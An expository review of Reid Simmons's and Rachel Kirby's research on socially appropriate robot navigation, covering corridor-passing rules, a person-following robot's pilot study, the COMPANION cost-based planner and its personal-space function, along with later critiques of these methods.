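# Reid Simmons and Rachel Kirby on Socially Appropriate Robot Navigation

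## Robots among people, and the first social rules at Carnegie Mellon (1996 to 2002)

Social robot navigation is the branch of robotics concerned with how robots should move around people. In the standard case, a robot and a person approach each other in a corridor and have to pass. Robots of the 1990s could already do this without a collision by using obstacle avoidance, the moment-to-moment steering that keeps a robot from hitting things. This method handles a person exactly as it handles a pillar or a chair.

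That treatment suits a pillar better than a person. A robot can pass ten centimetres from a pillar without trouble, but passing that close to a stranger would be alarming. People also watch the robot and change course in response. Walkers work out who goes where from gaze, body orientation and small shifts of path, and a robot offers few of these cues. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, point out that when people find a robot's motion hard to interpret, they may hesitate, give way unnecessarily or feel uneasy. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, mention the case of two pedestrians who dodge to the same side. A robot that heads for whichever side has slightly more room at that instant can cause the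 same confusion, because the person cannot tell in advance which side that will be.

Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh was one of the few places where researchers were working on how robots should move among people around 2000. Reid Simmons, a roboticist there, wrote the steering methods that his group's robots used, then helped build robots that follow social conventions, the unwritten rules people follow when moving near each other. Rachel Kirby, who first published as Rachel Gockley, wrote her doctoral thesis on such robots. The university's Robotics Institute lists Simmons and the interaction designer Jodi Forlizzi as co-chairs of her thesis committee. The three worked together on the COMPANION framework, a planning method that treats social conventions as costs, and on a robot that follows a person. *Natural Person-Following Behavior for Social Robots* (Kirby, Forlizzi and Simmons,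 2007) describes that robot.

Kirby stated the claim behind this work most plainly in her thesis proposal, *Robot Navigation for Social Tasks* (Gockley 2007). She argued that ordinary obstacle avoidance does not give socially acceptable results because it does not distinguish people from other objects. A robot that moves as people do, she wrote, will be easy to understand and appear predictable, which will help it interact with people and so complete its tasks. The argument assumes that human-like motion is easy to understand and that this helps a robot interact better with people, and either assumption could be false.

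### Personal space, and some terms

Personal space is the area around a person that others stay out of unless they have a reason to enter. Roboticists take their figures for it from the anthropologist Edward Hall. Hall talked to his colleague George Trager, a linguist, from different distances while Trager stood still. Whenever both men agreed that Hall's voice had shifted, they measured the distance between them, which gave them eight distances in all. Hall reduced these to four in *The Hidden Dimension*, after watching more people in social situations.

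| Zone | Distance | What Hall found there |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | Up to 18 inches (0.46 m) | Comforting, wrestling, whispering |
| Personal | 18 inches to 4 feet (0.46 to 1.2 m) | Talk about personal matters; at the outer edge two people can just touch fingers |
| Social | 4 to 12 feet (1.2 to 3.7 m) | Impersonal business, casual gatherings |
| Public | Beyond 12 feet (3.7 m) | Formal speech; an alert person has time to evade a threat |

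Hall's subjects were healthy, middle-class adults, mainly from the northeastern seaboard of the United States. He called his descriptions "only a first approximation" and did not take them to represent Americans in general, let alone everyone. He also noted that noise, poor light and some moods bring people closer together.

Roboticists nonetheless still use Hall's distances. Personal space is the social norm they model most often, according to *SoGuDiff* (2026), a paper on steering robots by social norms. *Look Further* (2026) describes a delivery robot for apartment buildings that stops or slows down 1.2 metres from a person in two of the behaviours tested. The designers chose this distance because it is the inner edge of Hall's social zone and because earlier research had found that people were comfortable at 1.19 metres.

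Hall's distances fit a corridor badly, though. They describe people who are dealing with each other, mostly standing or sitting, rather than a person walking past a robot. As late as 2021, Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues wrote in *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human* that experiments on how a robot should avoid a person comfortably were largely missing. The distances can also be too large for the space available. In a corridor two metres wide, a robot and a person who are each half a metre across can leave at most one metre between them, even with both against the walls. A strict ban on entering the 1.2-metre zone would therefore prevent the robot from passing. A usable rule has to let the robot come closer where space is tight, and has to cover which side the robot takes as well as how much room it leaves.

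Whether people can read a robot's movement is a separate question from how near it comes. Legible motion lets an observer quickly tell where the robot is going. Predictable motion matches what an observer expects when they already know the goal. A robot that moves early to one side of a corridor makes its passing side legible, even if someone who knew its destination would have expected it to drive straight for longer. Acceptance is people's willingness to have a robot near them. Researchers measure it through comfort, trust, ratings or behaviour, and a robot can do well on one of these and badly on another.

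### Simmons's two steering methods

The Carnegie Mellon robots got their first social rule for corridors as an addition to an existing steering program, which Simmons (1996) described in *The Curvature-Velocity Method for Local Obstacle Avoidance*. The program chooses a forward speed and a turning speed, which together determine the circular arc the robot will follow. The motors' limits on speed and acceleration rule out some pairs of speeds, and nearby obstacles restrict the choice further. The program scores each remaining pair and sends the best one to the wheels.

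Matellán Olivera and Simmons, in *Implementing Human-Acceptable Navigational Behavior and a Fuzzy Controller for an Autonomous Robot*, give the score as a weighted sum:

score = α₁ × free distance + α₂ × heading + α₃ × speed

Free distance is the length of arc the robot can travel before it hits something, divided by a limit of three metres. Heading is 1 when the arc turns the robot to the commanded direction and falls towards 0 as the arc turns it away. Speed is the robot's forward speed as a fraction of its maximum. Each α is a weight that sets how much its term counts relative to the others, and typical values were 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3.

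As an invented example, suppose a robot can drive at full speed either straight towards its goal, with an obstacle 1.5 metres ahead, or along a curve 30 degrees off course, with three clear metres ahead. The straight path scores 0.6 × 0.5 for free distance, 0.1 for heading and 0.3 for speed, or 0.70 in total. The curve scores 0.6 for free distance, about 0.08 for heading and 0.3 for speed, or about 0.98 in total, so the robot takes the curve. It would curve away from a person in the same way and for the same reason.

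Two years later, in *The lane-curvature method for local obstacle avoidance*, Ko and Simmons (1998) added a step before this one. Their Lane-Curvature Method first divides the space ahead into parallel lanes that run in the direction of the goal. The program enlarges each detected obstacle into a circle, and the circles determine where the lanes lie and how far each one stays clear. The program then picks a lane, works out the heading that will take the robot into it, and passes that heading to the Curvature-Velocity Method, which sets the speeds.

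A lane scores higher if it has a long free distance and is wide. It scores lower if the robot must turn far from its current heading to enter it, or far from the direction of the goal. The weights on these four terms were in the ratio 6:1:6:1, so a long free distance and a small change of heading counted for much more than a wide lane.

Because the lane step now handled most obstacle avoidance, the group also changed the weights in the velocity step, lowering free distance from 0.6 to 0.1 and raising heading from 0.1 to 0.6. In the example above, the arc along the commanded heading now scores higher than the curve, 0.95 to 0.90, so the robot stays in its chosen lane. The robot drove smoothly and reliably in offices, but neither formula has a term for people, customs or what others in the corridor might expect.

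### A robot that waits its turn

The earliest of the group's social robots had to deal with people who were standing still. Nakauchi and Simmons (1999), in *Social Behavioral Robot that Stands in Line*, described a robot that could queue with people to buy a cup of coffee. A robot with only obstacle avoidance would treat the queue as a row of objects and take the efficient route around it to the counter, which people would consider pushing in.

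To behave properly, the robot has to recognise when several people standing near each other form a line, and Nakauchi and Simmons used personal space to do this. People in a queue stand close enough to the person in front to show that they are waiting, but far enough back not to crowd them, so a queue has a characteristic spacing. The robot detected people with stereo vision, which estimates distance by comparing images from two cameras, and matched what it found against a model of a line built from personal spaces.

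Hall's table was not enough to determine the size of those spaces, because he had not set out to study queues. In their fuller account, *A Social Robot that Stands in Line* (2000), Nakauchi and Simmons report that they measured how much personal space people keep when they form a line. This was sensible, and later designers who simply borrowed 1.2 metres skipped this step. As evidence, Nakauchi and Simmons demonstrated that the whole system worked, from finding the queue to getting the coffee. This showed that a robot can follow the convention, but not whether the people in the queue liked the robot any better for it.

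The two treated personal space as a region for the robot to keep out of, as most later work does, but they also used it as a source of information. The robot used the spaces people kept between them in the queue to work out what they were doing and where its own place was.

### A preferred side for Amelia

In the summer of 2001 Vicente Matellán Olivera, from the Universidad Rey Juan Carlos in Spain, worked on the corridor problem during a short visit to Simmons's laboratory. He used Amelia, a commercial B21 robot with rings of sonar and infrared sensors and a top speed of 32 inches (about 0.8 metres) per second. Amelia steered by the Lane-Curvature Method. In work published in 2002, Matellán Olivera and Simmons wrote that the method was reliable but its behaviour was not "socially acceptable", because it searched for the best path without accounting for how that path crossed people's paths.

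Their example is a person who comes down the middle of a corridor towards the robot, leaving one lane on the left and one on the right. Both lanes are clear for the full distance that the program considers, and both need the same change of heading. Three of the four weighted terms in the lane formula are therefore equal for the two lanes, and the choice depends only on width. If the person is walking even a few centimetres to one side, the robot takes the other. Someone approaching from ten metres away could hardly guess which side the robot will take.

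The remedy was one more term, with its own weight β₅, for the side of the corridor on which people customarily pass:

lane score = β₁ × free distance + β₂ × width − β₃ × change from current heading − β₄ × change from goal heading + β₅ × closeness to the preferred side

The last term in the printed formula is labeled a distance to the preferred side, but it is added, so the formula as printed would favor the lanes farthest from that side. Matellán Olivera and Simmons describe the opposite, which requires the term to grow as a lane gets closer to the preferred side, as it does in the version given here.

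Suppose, again with invented figures, that the left lane has a width of 1 on the program's scale, the right lane has a width of 0.8, and the preferred side is the right. Before the change, the left lane scores 0.2 higher. After it, only the right lane gains β₅, so the robot goes right whenever β₅ is larger than 0.2. The preference can still be outweighed. If a trolley halves the free distance in the right lane, that lane loses a further 3 points, because free distance has a weight of 6, and β₅ would then have to exceed 3.2 to keep the robot on the right. How strongly Amelia held to its side therefore depends on the size of β₅, which Matellán Olivera and Simmons do not give.

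An operator could set the preferred side to right, left or none, and with none the robot went back to the original method. Matellán Olivera and Simmons included the setting because they regarded the side as a "cultural" variable, writing that in busy corridors people in Japan tend to keep left and people in Spain usually keep right. *ACME* (2026), which presents social navigation data from several cultures, also counts the side of the corridor among cultural conventions. Francis and colleagues observe that neither side is better in itself, and that the benefit comes from everyone choosing the same one. Keeping right therefore helps only where it is the custom, whereas staying well clear of people does them some good whatever they expect of the robot. Where everybody keeps left, a robot that keeps right will cause more trouble than one with no preference.

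There is little evidence that the new term helped. Matellán Olivera and Simmons ran Amelia through similar corridor meetings with the old and new methods, and they report that the new one picked lanes in a more "natural" way, so that people could behave normally as they passed. They give no number of participants, no ratings and no measurements of how anyone moved, and they call the work preliminary and say it needed completing before it could present real results. The work can fairly be read as a working idea and a clear argument about why the old formula fell short, but it is a very weak test of whether people accept a robot more readily when it keeps to the right.

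The method also had a limit that no choice of weights could remove. Amelia's sensor map recorded where things were, but not whether or in which direction they were moving. The control software was designed to leave such matters to a higher level. The lane formula could therefore treat a person walking towards the robot, a person standing at a noticeboard and a filing cabinet left in the corridor alike, and the robot would keep to the right of each. At the start of their paper, Matellán Olivera and Simmons name two social rules for robots. The first is to follow the invisible lanes that people keep to in corridors, which the new term partly achieved. The second is not to cross in front of moving people, which requires a robot to know which of the shapes around it are people and where they are heading.

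## A robot that follows a person, and the claim it was built to test (2007)

Amelia didn't need to distinguish people from furniture to keep to the right, but a robot that accompanies someone has to pick out and track that person. By 2007 the group wanted robots that could walk beside people. As a step towards this, Kirby and colleagues studied a robot that followed behind a person. They used Grace, which was about as tall as a person and had a face on a screen.

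They expected the way Grace moved to affect more than its appearance, because people who find a robot's motion predictable and easy to understand will trust it more, feel more comfortable near it, and be easier to keep safe. Gockley's thesis proposal, presented two months later, adds that people understand the robot because it moves by human conventions.

The two versions differ slightly. A tram is very easy to predict but moves nothing like a person, so people might trust a robot that moves predictably even if it doesn't copy human habits at all. Together, the two versions form a three-step argument, and any step could fail while the others held.

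| Link | What has to be true | What a study would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| From conventions to understanding | People find a robot easier to read or predict when it moves by human conventions | Whether people can tell where the robot is going, or whether it does what they expected |
| From understanding to comfort and trust | People who can read a robot feel more at ease with it and rely on it more | Comfort and trust, with a robot that is easier to read and one that is harder |
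| From comfort and trust to acceptance | People who feel at ease are willing to have the robot near them | What people do, such as letting the robot come close or continuing to use it |

If a study measures acceptance by asking people how comfortable they felt, the third link holds by definition, so the table requires behavioural evidence for that link. Safety does not depend on the whole chain, because someone who can predict a robot's path can step out of its way whether or not they like having it around.

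### Finding a person by their legs

Grace detected people with a laser rangefinder, which sweeps a beam across the room at a fixed height and records the distance to the nearest surface at each angle. A standing person appears in the resulting flat outline as two small curves, one for each leg.

The tracking software worked in three steps:

1. It divided each scan into segments, which are runs of neighbouring readings that probably come from the same surface.
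2. It looked for segments that could be legs and matched them into pairs. Each pair became a candidate person.
3. It gave each candidate a particle filter, a program that tracks something by keeping many guesses about where it is. Each filter had 100 of these guesses, or particles.

With each new scan, a particle filter shifts its guesses to allow for how the person may have moved and compares them with the new readings. It then draws a new set in which good guesses appear several times and poor ones tend to drop out. This helps when one leg briefly hides the other and the laser detects only one segment, because the guesses stay clustered where the person should be and the filter can recover when both legs reappear.

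The second step was the weak one, because the tracker confused people with chairs, whose legs are also narrow and stand in pairs. *Person-following and Detection in an Indoor Environment* (2009), a post from ROS, a project that makes shared software for robots, describes a leg tracker that also often confused legs with other obstacles. Its developers combined it with a face detector and a detector for shapes at person height, because none of the three was reliable enough alone. A face detector works only when the person is close and facing the robot, so it does little for a robot that is behind someone. Many later robots use neural networks to recognise the whole body in camera images, according to *Human following and guidance by autonomous mobile robots*, a review by Eirale, Martini and Chiaberge (2025).

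Grace tried to stay 120 centimetres from the person, the outer edge of Hall's personal zone, and stopped if the distance fell below 90. Its top speed was 70 centimetres per second, about half normal walking pace, so anyone it followed had to walk slowly. Later designers have used similar distances. *Follow-Bench* (Ye, Situ and colleagues, 2025), a simulated test for person-following programs, sets a default of 1.5 metres between the centres of the person and the robot, which leaves a gap of about 0.85 metres with the body sizes it uses.

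### Cutting the corner or retracing the route

Grace could follow a person in two ways. In direction-following, it headed for the person's current position, while the Curvature-Velocity Method kept it clear of obstacles. In path-following, it drove along the route the person had taken.

Direction-following and path-following look much the same in a straight corridor but differ when the person turns. Suppose someone crossing an open lobby turns left 90 degrees and walks one metre in the new direction, while Grace is still one metre short of the turning point. A direction-following robot turns 45 degrees and cuts the corner, driving straight at the person, who is 1.4 metres away. A path-following robot drives one metre to the turning point, turns left, and drives another metre to where the person was standing. During the first metre, it could look as if it were going on without them.

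Kirby and colleagues also measured how reliably the robot tracked the person. At high speed, it travelled about 30 metres on average between losing track of the person, which takes about 43 seconds at 70 centimetres per second. At about 45 centimetres per second, it travelled more than 320 metres, or roughly twelve minutes. The choice of method did not significantly affect tracking, and both methods kept similar distances from the person.

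If path-following had lost the person much more often, observers in the pilot study might have rated it lower for that rather than for the route it took. The trials make this explanation less likely but do not rule it out, since a small set of trials can easily miss a real difference.

### What ten observers thought

In the pilot study, ten people with experience in robotics watched Grace follow someone by each method and rated what they saw. Direction-following averaged 5.0 for how well the robot met their expectations, compared with 3.7 for path-following. It averaged 4.0 for how natural the behaviour was, compared with 2.9. Both differences had p-values below 0.01, meaning that gaps this large would occur less than one time in a hundred if the method made no difference to the ratings.

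These results are relevant to the first link of the chain. The observers knew that Grace was supposed to be following someone, so a high score for meeting expectations suggests that its motion was predictable. It does not show that the motion was legible, because the observers did not have to work out the robot's goal. The results also do not establish the link from conventions, because neither method contained a rule about how people walk behind each other. The method that observers found more natural simply drove towards the person. The pilot suggests that motion people find natural also tends to be motion they expect, but it compared only two kinds of motion.

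The observers also rated Grace's distance from the person, but the paper's table and text give opposite labels to the ends of that scale, so the scores don't show whether the distance was suitable.

The ten observers watched as one group, which weakens the result because they could pick up on each other's reactions and all judged the same demonstration. If Grace happened to hesitate at a bad moment while using one method, all ten saw it. The small p-values suggest that similar observers would have rated that demonstration similarly, but they are little evidence of how people would have rated a different one. Researchers usually counterbalance the order of the methods, showing half of the participants one first and half the other, so that any advantage of coming first or second cancels out. Kirby and colleagues did not do this, so some of the preference may be due to the order.

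Kirby and colleagues responded to the concern about the observers' background by saying that the relative difference between the methods should hold for other people. That is reasonable if experience with robots only makes someone judge both methods more harshly or more kindly, but less convincing if it changes what people look for. When the robot drives past the turning, a roboticist may recognise that it is replaying a stored route and find it mechanical, while someone else may see a robot taking care to go where it was led. The response also addresses only the choice of observers, and an effect of order or one clumsy run would change the relative difference.

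The pilot's most serious limit is that it did not measure trust, comfort or safety, so it left the second and third links in the chain untested. None of the people who gave ratings had been followed by the robot.

### Watching a robot and being followed by one

An observer standing to one side can see the whole turn, but the person being followed may only hear the motors and glance back now and then, and might never notice whether the robot cuts a corner. What that person is doing also matters. In the preliminary study *Task Influence on Perceptions of a Person-Following Robot and Following-Angle Preferences*, a robot followed 32 people at three angles, once while they did a listening task and once while they did a visual one. As the angle increased, people became more satisfied with the robot during the listening task and less satisfied during the visual task. During the listening task,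 they were also more aware of how the robot was following them. The observers in the 2007 pilot only watched, so we can learn little from them about how people feel when a robot follows them during either kind of task.

In *Studying Navigation as a Form of Interaction*, Scales, Aycard and Auberge tested a robot in conditions closer to ordinary use. They recruited ten bystanders, six at a crowded public event and four in the entrance hall of a research building, and gave them an errand to run with the robot. They told the bystanders that the robot would follow them, but not where it would position itself. The robot stayed behind five of them, which caused no confusion. With the other five, it tried to travel on their right, so it first had to turn right. All five took this turn to mean that the robot had stopped following them. Very often they began to move right too, the robot moved further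 right to get beside them, and both headed in the wrong direction.

Human companions often walk side by side, so by the first step of the argument this robot should have been easy to understand. Part of the trouble was that its top speed of 60 centimetres per second was often too slow for it to catch up. Two participants tried again after learning what the robot was attempting, and it stayed beside them as long as they kept to its pace. Each condition had only five participants, but all five in one condition made the same mistake. A robot can confuse people while moving towards a position that is normal for a human companion.

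Scales and colleagues had also run a laboratory version with four people who knew in advance where the robot would be, and saw no difference between the two positions. If they had stopped there, they would have missed the problem. This is a good reason to be careful with studies whose participants know what the robot is meant to do, as the observers did in 2007.

Kirby and colleagues were unusual in asking for people's opinions at all, even in small studies. Honig, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Socially Aware Person-Following Robots*, reviewed 221 articles on such robots and found that only 25 reported proper user studies. Later researchers have drawn stronger conclusions from Kirby and colleagues' pilot than it supports. Ye and colleagues cite it as having "demonstrated" that heading for the person's latest position is more human-like and socially compliant than retracing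 their route. The pilot gives some support to the claim about human-likeness but very little to the one about social compliance, since motion can look natural and still break a social rule, for example by cutting across someone else's path.

A better argument for direction-following does not depend on anyone's ratings. Eirale and colleagues point out that a route which was clear when the person walked it may be blocked by the time the robot gets there. A robot that heads for the person's latest position can go around the blockage. The six programs that Ye and colleagues compared all work in roughly this way, steering the robot toward a point at a set distance and angle from the person. Two use a prediction of where the person is about to be.

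### A hybrid of the two methods

Kirby and colleagues thought path-following might suit some situations better, and they proposed a hybrid in which the robot would choose between the two methods itself. For example, a person might lead the robot around a wet patch of floor, or around a table whose top is higher than the laser beam. The robot cannot detect the reason for the detour, so if it cuts the corner, it may drive into the hazard. In an open lobby with nothing to avoid, the robot gains little by copying every curve.

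Deciding when to switch is difficult because a robot that cannot detect the wet floor has no direct way of knowing that it should retrace the person's steps. Switching could also make the robot harder to predict, which by the group's own argument would make people trust it somewhat less. Someone used to a robot that cuts corners will be surprised when it drives past one. In her doctoral thesis, *Social Robot Navigation*, Kirby (2010) instead used a single planner that weighed social conventions against the length of the route, both for passing people in hallways and for escorting them side by side.

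## Social conventions as costs in a path planner (2009 to 2010)

To weigh a convention against the length of a route, a planner has to measure both on one scale. Kirby, Simmons and Forlizzi (2009), in *COMPANION*, used a scale of penalties. The name stands for Constraint-Optimizing Method for Person-Acceptable Navigation. In this framework each social convention becomes a cost function, a formula that gives each position or movement a penalty. The path planner multiplies each penalty by a weight, adds up the results along the route, and picks the route with the lowest total:

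route cost = w₁ × distance + w₂ × intrusion on personal space + w₃ × passing on the wrong side + …

A social constraint in COMPANION is a preference that adds to a path's cost when violated, so the robot can still pass on the wrong side if the proper side is blocked. Engineers often use "constraint" more strictly, for a limit that a plan must never break.

For hallways, the group used six costs.

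| Cost | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Distance | Taking a longer route |
| Obstacle avoidance | Coming too close to walls and furniture |
| Personal space | Coming close to a person |
| Passing side | Passing a person on the left instead of the right |
| Default velocity | Departing from the robot's usual speed |
| Inertia | Turning away from the current direction |

Without the costs for speed and turning, a robot might weave or change pace to save a few centimetres, and people would find it harder to predict.

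Sisbot and colleagues had already published a planner that accounted for people's comfort in 2007. Mateus, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient and Robust Pedestrian Detection using Deep Learning for Human-Aware Navigation*, describe its costs for entering someone's personal space, leaving their field of view and appearing in it suddenly. Ferrer, Garrell and colleagues, in *Robot Social-Aware Navigation Framework to Accompany People walking Side-by-Side*, warn that keeping the robot visible in this way could produce very unnatural paths. COMPANION added rules such as keeping right, which people follow more out of custom than for comfort. Kirby and colleagues also claimed that the framework's ability to handle any number of conventions was new.

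### Planning a route and reacting on the way

Amelia's lane formula scored only the lane the robot should take next, whereas COMPANION scores the whole route and includes the people along it.

Planning further ahead gives both the robot and the person more time. Suppose a robot drives at 0.8 metres per second towards someone walking at 1.4, so the gap closes at 2.2 metres per second. A steering program that looks three metres ahead has about 1.4 seconds to choose a side and move there. A planner that accounts for the person from ten metres away has about 4.5 seconds. If the robot starts to move over at once, the person also has several seconds to see which side it has chosen.

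A planner can also accept a small cost now to avoid a larger one later. If a person is about to come through a narrow doorway, waiting in the wide part of the corridor may have a lower total cost than meeting them in the doorway. A program that scores only the next movement cannot make this comparison. The social force model, a common alternative, treats the robot as a particle attracted by its goal and repelled by people and obstacles. *Learning Human–Robot Proxemics Models from Experimental Data* (2025) points out that these forces can cancel out and leave the robot stuck.

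However, a long plan depends on accurate predictions of where people will be. Mateus and colleagues' planner periodically computes a new path because people may walk into the scene. Mundane (2026), in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation*, compared two planners that look four seconds ahead in a simulated corridor. One treated people as fixed points at their current positions and hit someone in 82% of runs with seven pedestrians. The other predicted their movement, put a cost around each predicted position, and hit nobody. The planners also used different formulas for the cost of being near a person, so prediction may not account for the whole difference.

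### The personal-space function

The cost for personal space is highest at the person and falls smoothly with distance. For a person at the origin who faces along the x axis, it is

cost = exp(−(x²/2σ² + y²/2σₛ²))

Here x is the robot's distance ahead of the person (negative if it is behind) and y is its distance to the side, both measured relative to the person's heading. Each σ is a spread in metres: σ is σₕ in front of the person and σᵣ behind, while σₛ applies to both sides. A larger spread makes the cost fall more slowly in that direction.

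Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Socially Aware Motion Planning for Service Robots Using LiDAR and RGB-D Camera*, take these spreads from Kirby's thesis:

σₕ = max(2v, 0.5), σₛ = ⅔σₕ, σᵣ = ½σₕ

The person's walking speed v is in metres per second, so the front spread is the distance they will cover in the next two seconds, with a minimum of half a metre. *Defining Adaptive Proxemic Zones for Activity-aware Navigation* (Ginés Clavero, Martín Rico and colleagues, 2020) reprints a figure from the thesis with spreads of 2, 4/3 and 1. The rule gives these values for someone walking at 1 metre per second. A robot two metres from that person has the following costs.

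| Robot's position | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| In front | exp(−4/8) | 0.61 |
| Beside | exp(−4/3.56) | 0.32 |
| Behind | exp(−4/2) | 0.14 |

The cost at two metres in front is therefore more than four times the cost at two metres behind. The robot would have to be four metres in front for the cost to fall to 0.14.

Because the cost changes gradually with distance, it also works in a two-metre corridor, where a strict 1.2-metre limit fails. Suppose the robot and the walker are each half a metre across and the walker keeps close to one wall. If the robot drives down the middle, their centres are 0.75 metres apart as they pass, and the cost is 0.85. If it keeps to the other wall, their centres are 1.5 metres apart and the cost is 0.53. The lower cost favours the path along the wall, but the planner can still route the robot through the corridor.

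The cost function's long reach in front of the walker also favours moving over early. When the robot is still two metres ahead of the walker, the middle of the corridor has a cost of 0.52 and the far wall 0.32. A robot that changes sides only at the last moment accumulates the higher cost until then. Favouring an early move makes the robot's motion more legible, although the function contains no term for legibility.

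A cost can also express the side convention. Mateus and colleagues wanted their robot to overtake people on the left, so they added a second, narrow region of cost that extends far to each walker's right and hardly at all to the left. The same region would make an oncoming robot keep to its own right, which is the walker's left.

### How the weights decide

The weights determine which path the planner chooses when no path is lowest on every cost. In this invented example, a robot can pass a person on either side, the personal-space costs are equal, and distance has a weight of 1.

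| Route | Length | Side penalty | Total if the side weight is 0.5 | Total if the side weight is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 8.0 m | 4 | 10.0 | 8.2 |
| Right | 8.4 m | 0 | 8.4 | 8.4 |

With a weight of 0.5 the robot goes right, and with 0.05 it goes left. The choice changes at 0.1, where the penalty of 4 multiplied by the weight equals the extra 0.4 metres. The weight therefore sets how long a detour the robot will make to follow a social convention.

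In her thesis, *Social Robot Navigation*, Kirby showed in simulation how the robot's behaviour changes with different relative weights, or with costs for the conventions of another culture. For a place where people keep left, a designer can change the cost for the passing side and leave the rest of the planner alone. But the framework does not determine the weights. Someone has to decide how many metres the robot should detour to follow a convention, and a simulation cannot show whether people will agree with that choice.

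Social conventions should help a robot get through a busy corridor as well as keep clear of people, but a very high weight on people can stop it from arriving in time. Mundane gave the cost around people a weight of 1,000,000, compared with 1,000 for getting closer to the goal. The robot hit nobody in 300 runs, but in the densest crowds it failed to cover the 14 metres within 20 seconds in 59% of runs. At top speed it could have done so in seven.

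A robot's path depends on the number of costs as well as their weights. In *Socially-aware Object Transportation by a Mobile Manipulator in Static Planar Environments*, Ribeiro, Paes and Macharet (2025) planned routes for a simulated robot with an arm that carries a long bar or an L-shaped load. They applied Kirby's function at several points on the robot, because the load can pass close to a person even when the base does not. When most of the weight was on either the base or the load, that part kept its distance from people and the other came closer. Equal weights gave almost the same result as favouring the load, because the load had more points than any other part. Similarly, if a designer added two costs to COMPANION that both penalise closeness to people, the robot could give people more room even though no weight had changed.

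Adding costs along a route also means that a short, close pass can have a lower total than a long pass at a moderate distance. Four steps at a cost of 0.3 add up to 1.2, while one step at 0.9 and three at zero add up to 0.9. The planner would choose the close pass, though many people would probably mind it more.

### Later uses, and two criticisms

Designers have used the function in programs quite unlike the one Kirby wrote it for. Nguyen and colleagues used it on a real robot with a moment-to-moment steering program similar to Simmons's Curvature-Velocity Method. In their demonstrations, the robot steered away from a standing person and from the path of someone who walked in front of it. The function can therefore be useful without a planner for the whole route, but the robot then no longer looks far ahead, which was the reason for planning.

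Ginés Clavero, Matellán Olivera (the visitor who gave Amelia its preferred side) and colleagues changed the shape of the zone to suit what the person is doing. Someone cooking is likely to step sideways between the stove and the fridge, so they stretched the zone to the sides and let the robot pass behind. They also made everything within 0.4 metres of a person off limits, whatever the other costs, and opened a gap in the zone where a robot needs to come close to talk.

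In 100 simulated approaches, their robot spent 8% of the time in personal space, compared with 40% for standard navigation software. However, its closest distance to the person averaged 0.57 metres, compared with 0.68 for the standard software. It could come closer while intruding less presumably because the gap no longer counted as personal space. That is reasonable if the person wants to talk to the robot, but the improvement depends on how the designers defined the zone, and nobody asked people about it.

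Mateus and colleagues raised a more basic objection, that the function may let a robot pass too close behind someone who is standing still. When v is zero, the spread behind the person is only 0.25 metres, so a point half a metre behind them has a cost of 0.14, the same as a point two metres behind someone walking at 1 metre per second. A robot half a metre across could almost brush the person's back there. A small zone makes sense behind someone who is walking away from it, but a standing person stays where they are and cannot see what is behind them.

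Mateus and colleagues therefore used a circular zone for a standing person, which gives as much room behind as in front, and Nguyen and colleagues did the same. Ribeiro and colleagues kept the egg shape for people who stand still but set the front spread to 2 metres, four times what the speed rule gives. They also set any cost of 0.2 or less to zero, which puts the edge of the zone about 3.6 metres in front of the person and 1.8 metres behind. The flaw is therefore in how the zone shrinks as a person slows down, and a designer can fix it while keeping the general approach.

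The other criticism, from *Learning Human–Robot Proxemics Models from Experimental Data*, is that fixed parameters set by hand cannot capture differences between people or changes over time. Earlier studies also disagree about the shape of personal space. Some found that people wanted more room in front, while others found that they wanted more behind when someone approached, because they could not see there. People also tend to leave less room on the side of their dominant hand, but Kirby's function is the same on both sides.

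The researchers fitted a zone to recordings of people who walked around a standing group of three before joining it, giving a high cost to places where the newcomers seldom walked. They then used both the fitted zone and Kirby's function to score recordings of a remotely controlled robot doing the same task. The fitted zone mostly gave costs below 0.05, with peaks when the robot came too close to one member of the group. Kirby's function gave costs from about 0.1 to 0.9, and the researchers found it hard to tell which values meant bad behaviour.

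This makes the fitted zone a better tool for judging a recording, but does not show that the zone is better for planning. A planner compares routes, so the worse route must have a higher cost, but no fixed value has to mark bad behaviour. The test also used the same kind of situation as the fitting, which gave the new zone an advantage over a function for people walking in hallways. The fitted zone is still the same shape for everybody. The researchers say that individual zones would be possible with enough data, but a robot has no such data about a stranger it meets in a corridor.

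### Walking side by side

A robot that walks beside someone has to enter the area that the personal-space cost normally keeps it out of. In a simulated escort by Ginés Clavero and colleagues, a robot using an ordinary circular zone always trailed behind the person, because the positions beside them lay inside the zone. To walk alongside, the robot needs other costs that favor a position at the person's side.

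In *Social Robot Navigation*, Kirby extended COMPANION to represent a joint task, in which the robot and the person travel together, and identified the constraints needed for side-by-side escorting. In simulation, the robot sped up or slowed down to stay with the person around corners. At narrow points, it left the person's side, went through, and then returned to the person's side.

A robot travelling beside a person has to change speed sharply at a corner. Suppose the person walks around a right-angled bend at 1 metre per second, following a curve with a radius of one metre, while the robot stays one metre further out. The person covers about 1.6 metres and the robot 3.1, so the robot has to travel at 2 metres per second to keep level, nearly three times Grace's top speed. If they swap places, the robot has to slow to half the person's speed.

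When a doorway is too narrow for the robot and its companion to pass side by side, one has to go first, and the robot has to speed up or drop back before they reach it. Planning the route matters most here because a robot that reacts only once the space narrows may block the door or bump into its companion.

Kirby's simulations show that the planner can produce the manoeuvres, but not whether a real person would understand them and do their part. Simulated people move as programmed, whereas a real person may stop to hold the door. People can also easily misread a robot that is rejoining them, as Scales and colleagues found when their robot turned aside to take up a place beside people.

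The robot's wheels are part of the difficulty, because most robots, like cars, cannot move directly sideways. To shift half a metre towards a wall and back, they have to turn away from the person, drive forward and turn again, which looks much like leaving. The robot Companion, which Kirby describes at the end of *Social Robot Navigation*, can slide sideways. It can let someone past, or move closer to the person it is accompanying, while still facing the way they are both going.

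Kirby believed that this was an important social ability, and her argument is good, but she presented Companion as a platform for future research and showed the escorting only in simulation. A robot that can move in any direction must also decide which way to face, because it could just as easily travel down a corridor facing the wall. Mateus and colleagues list facing the direction of movement among the human habits that her approach covers.

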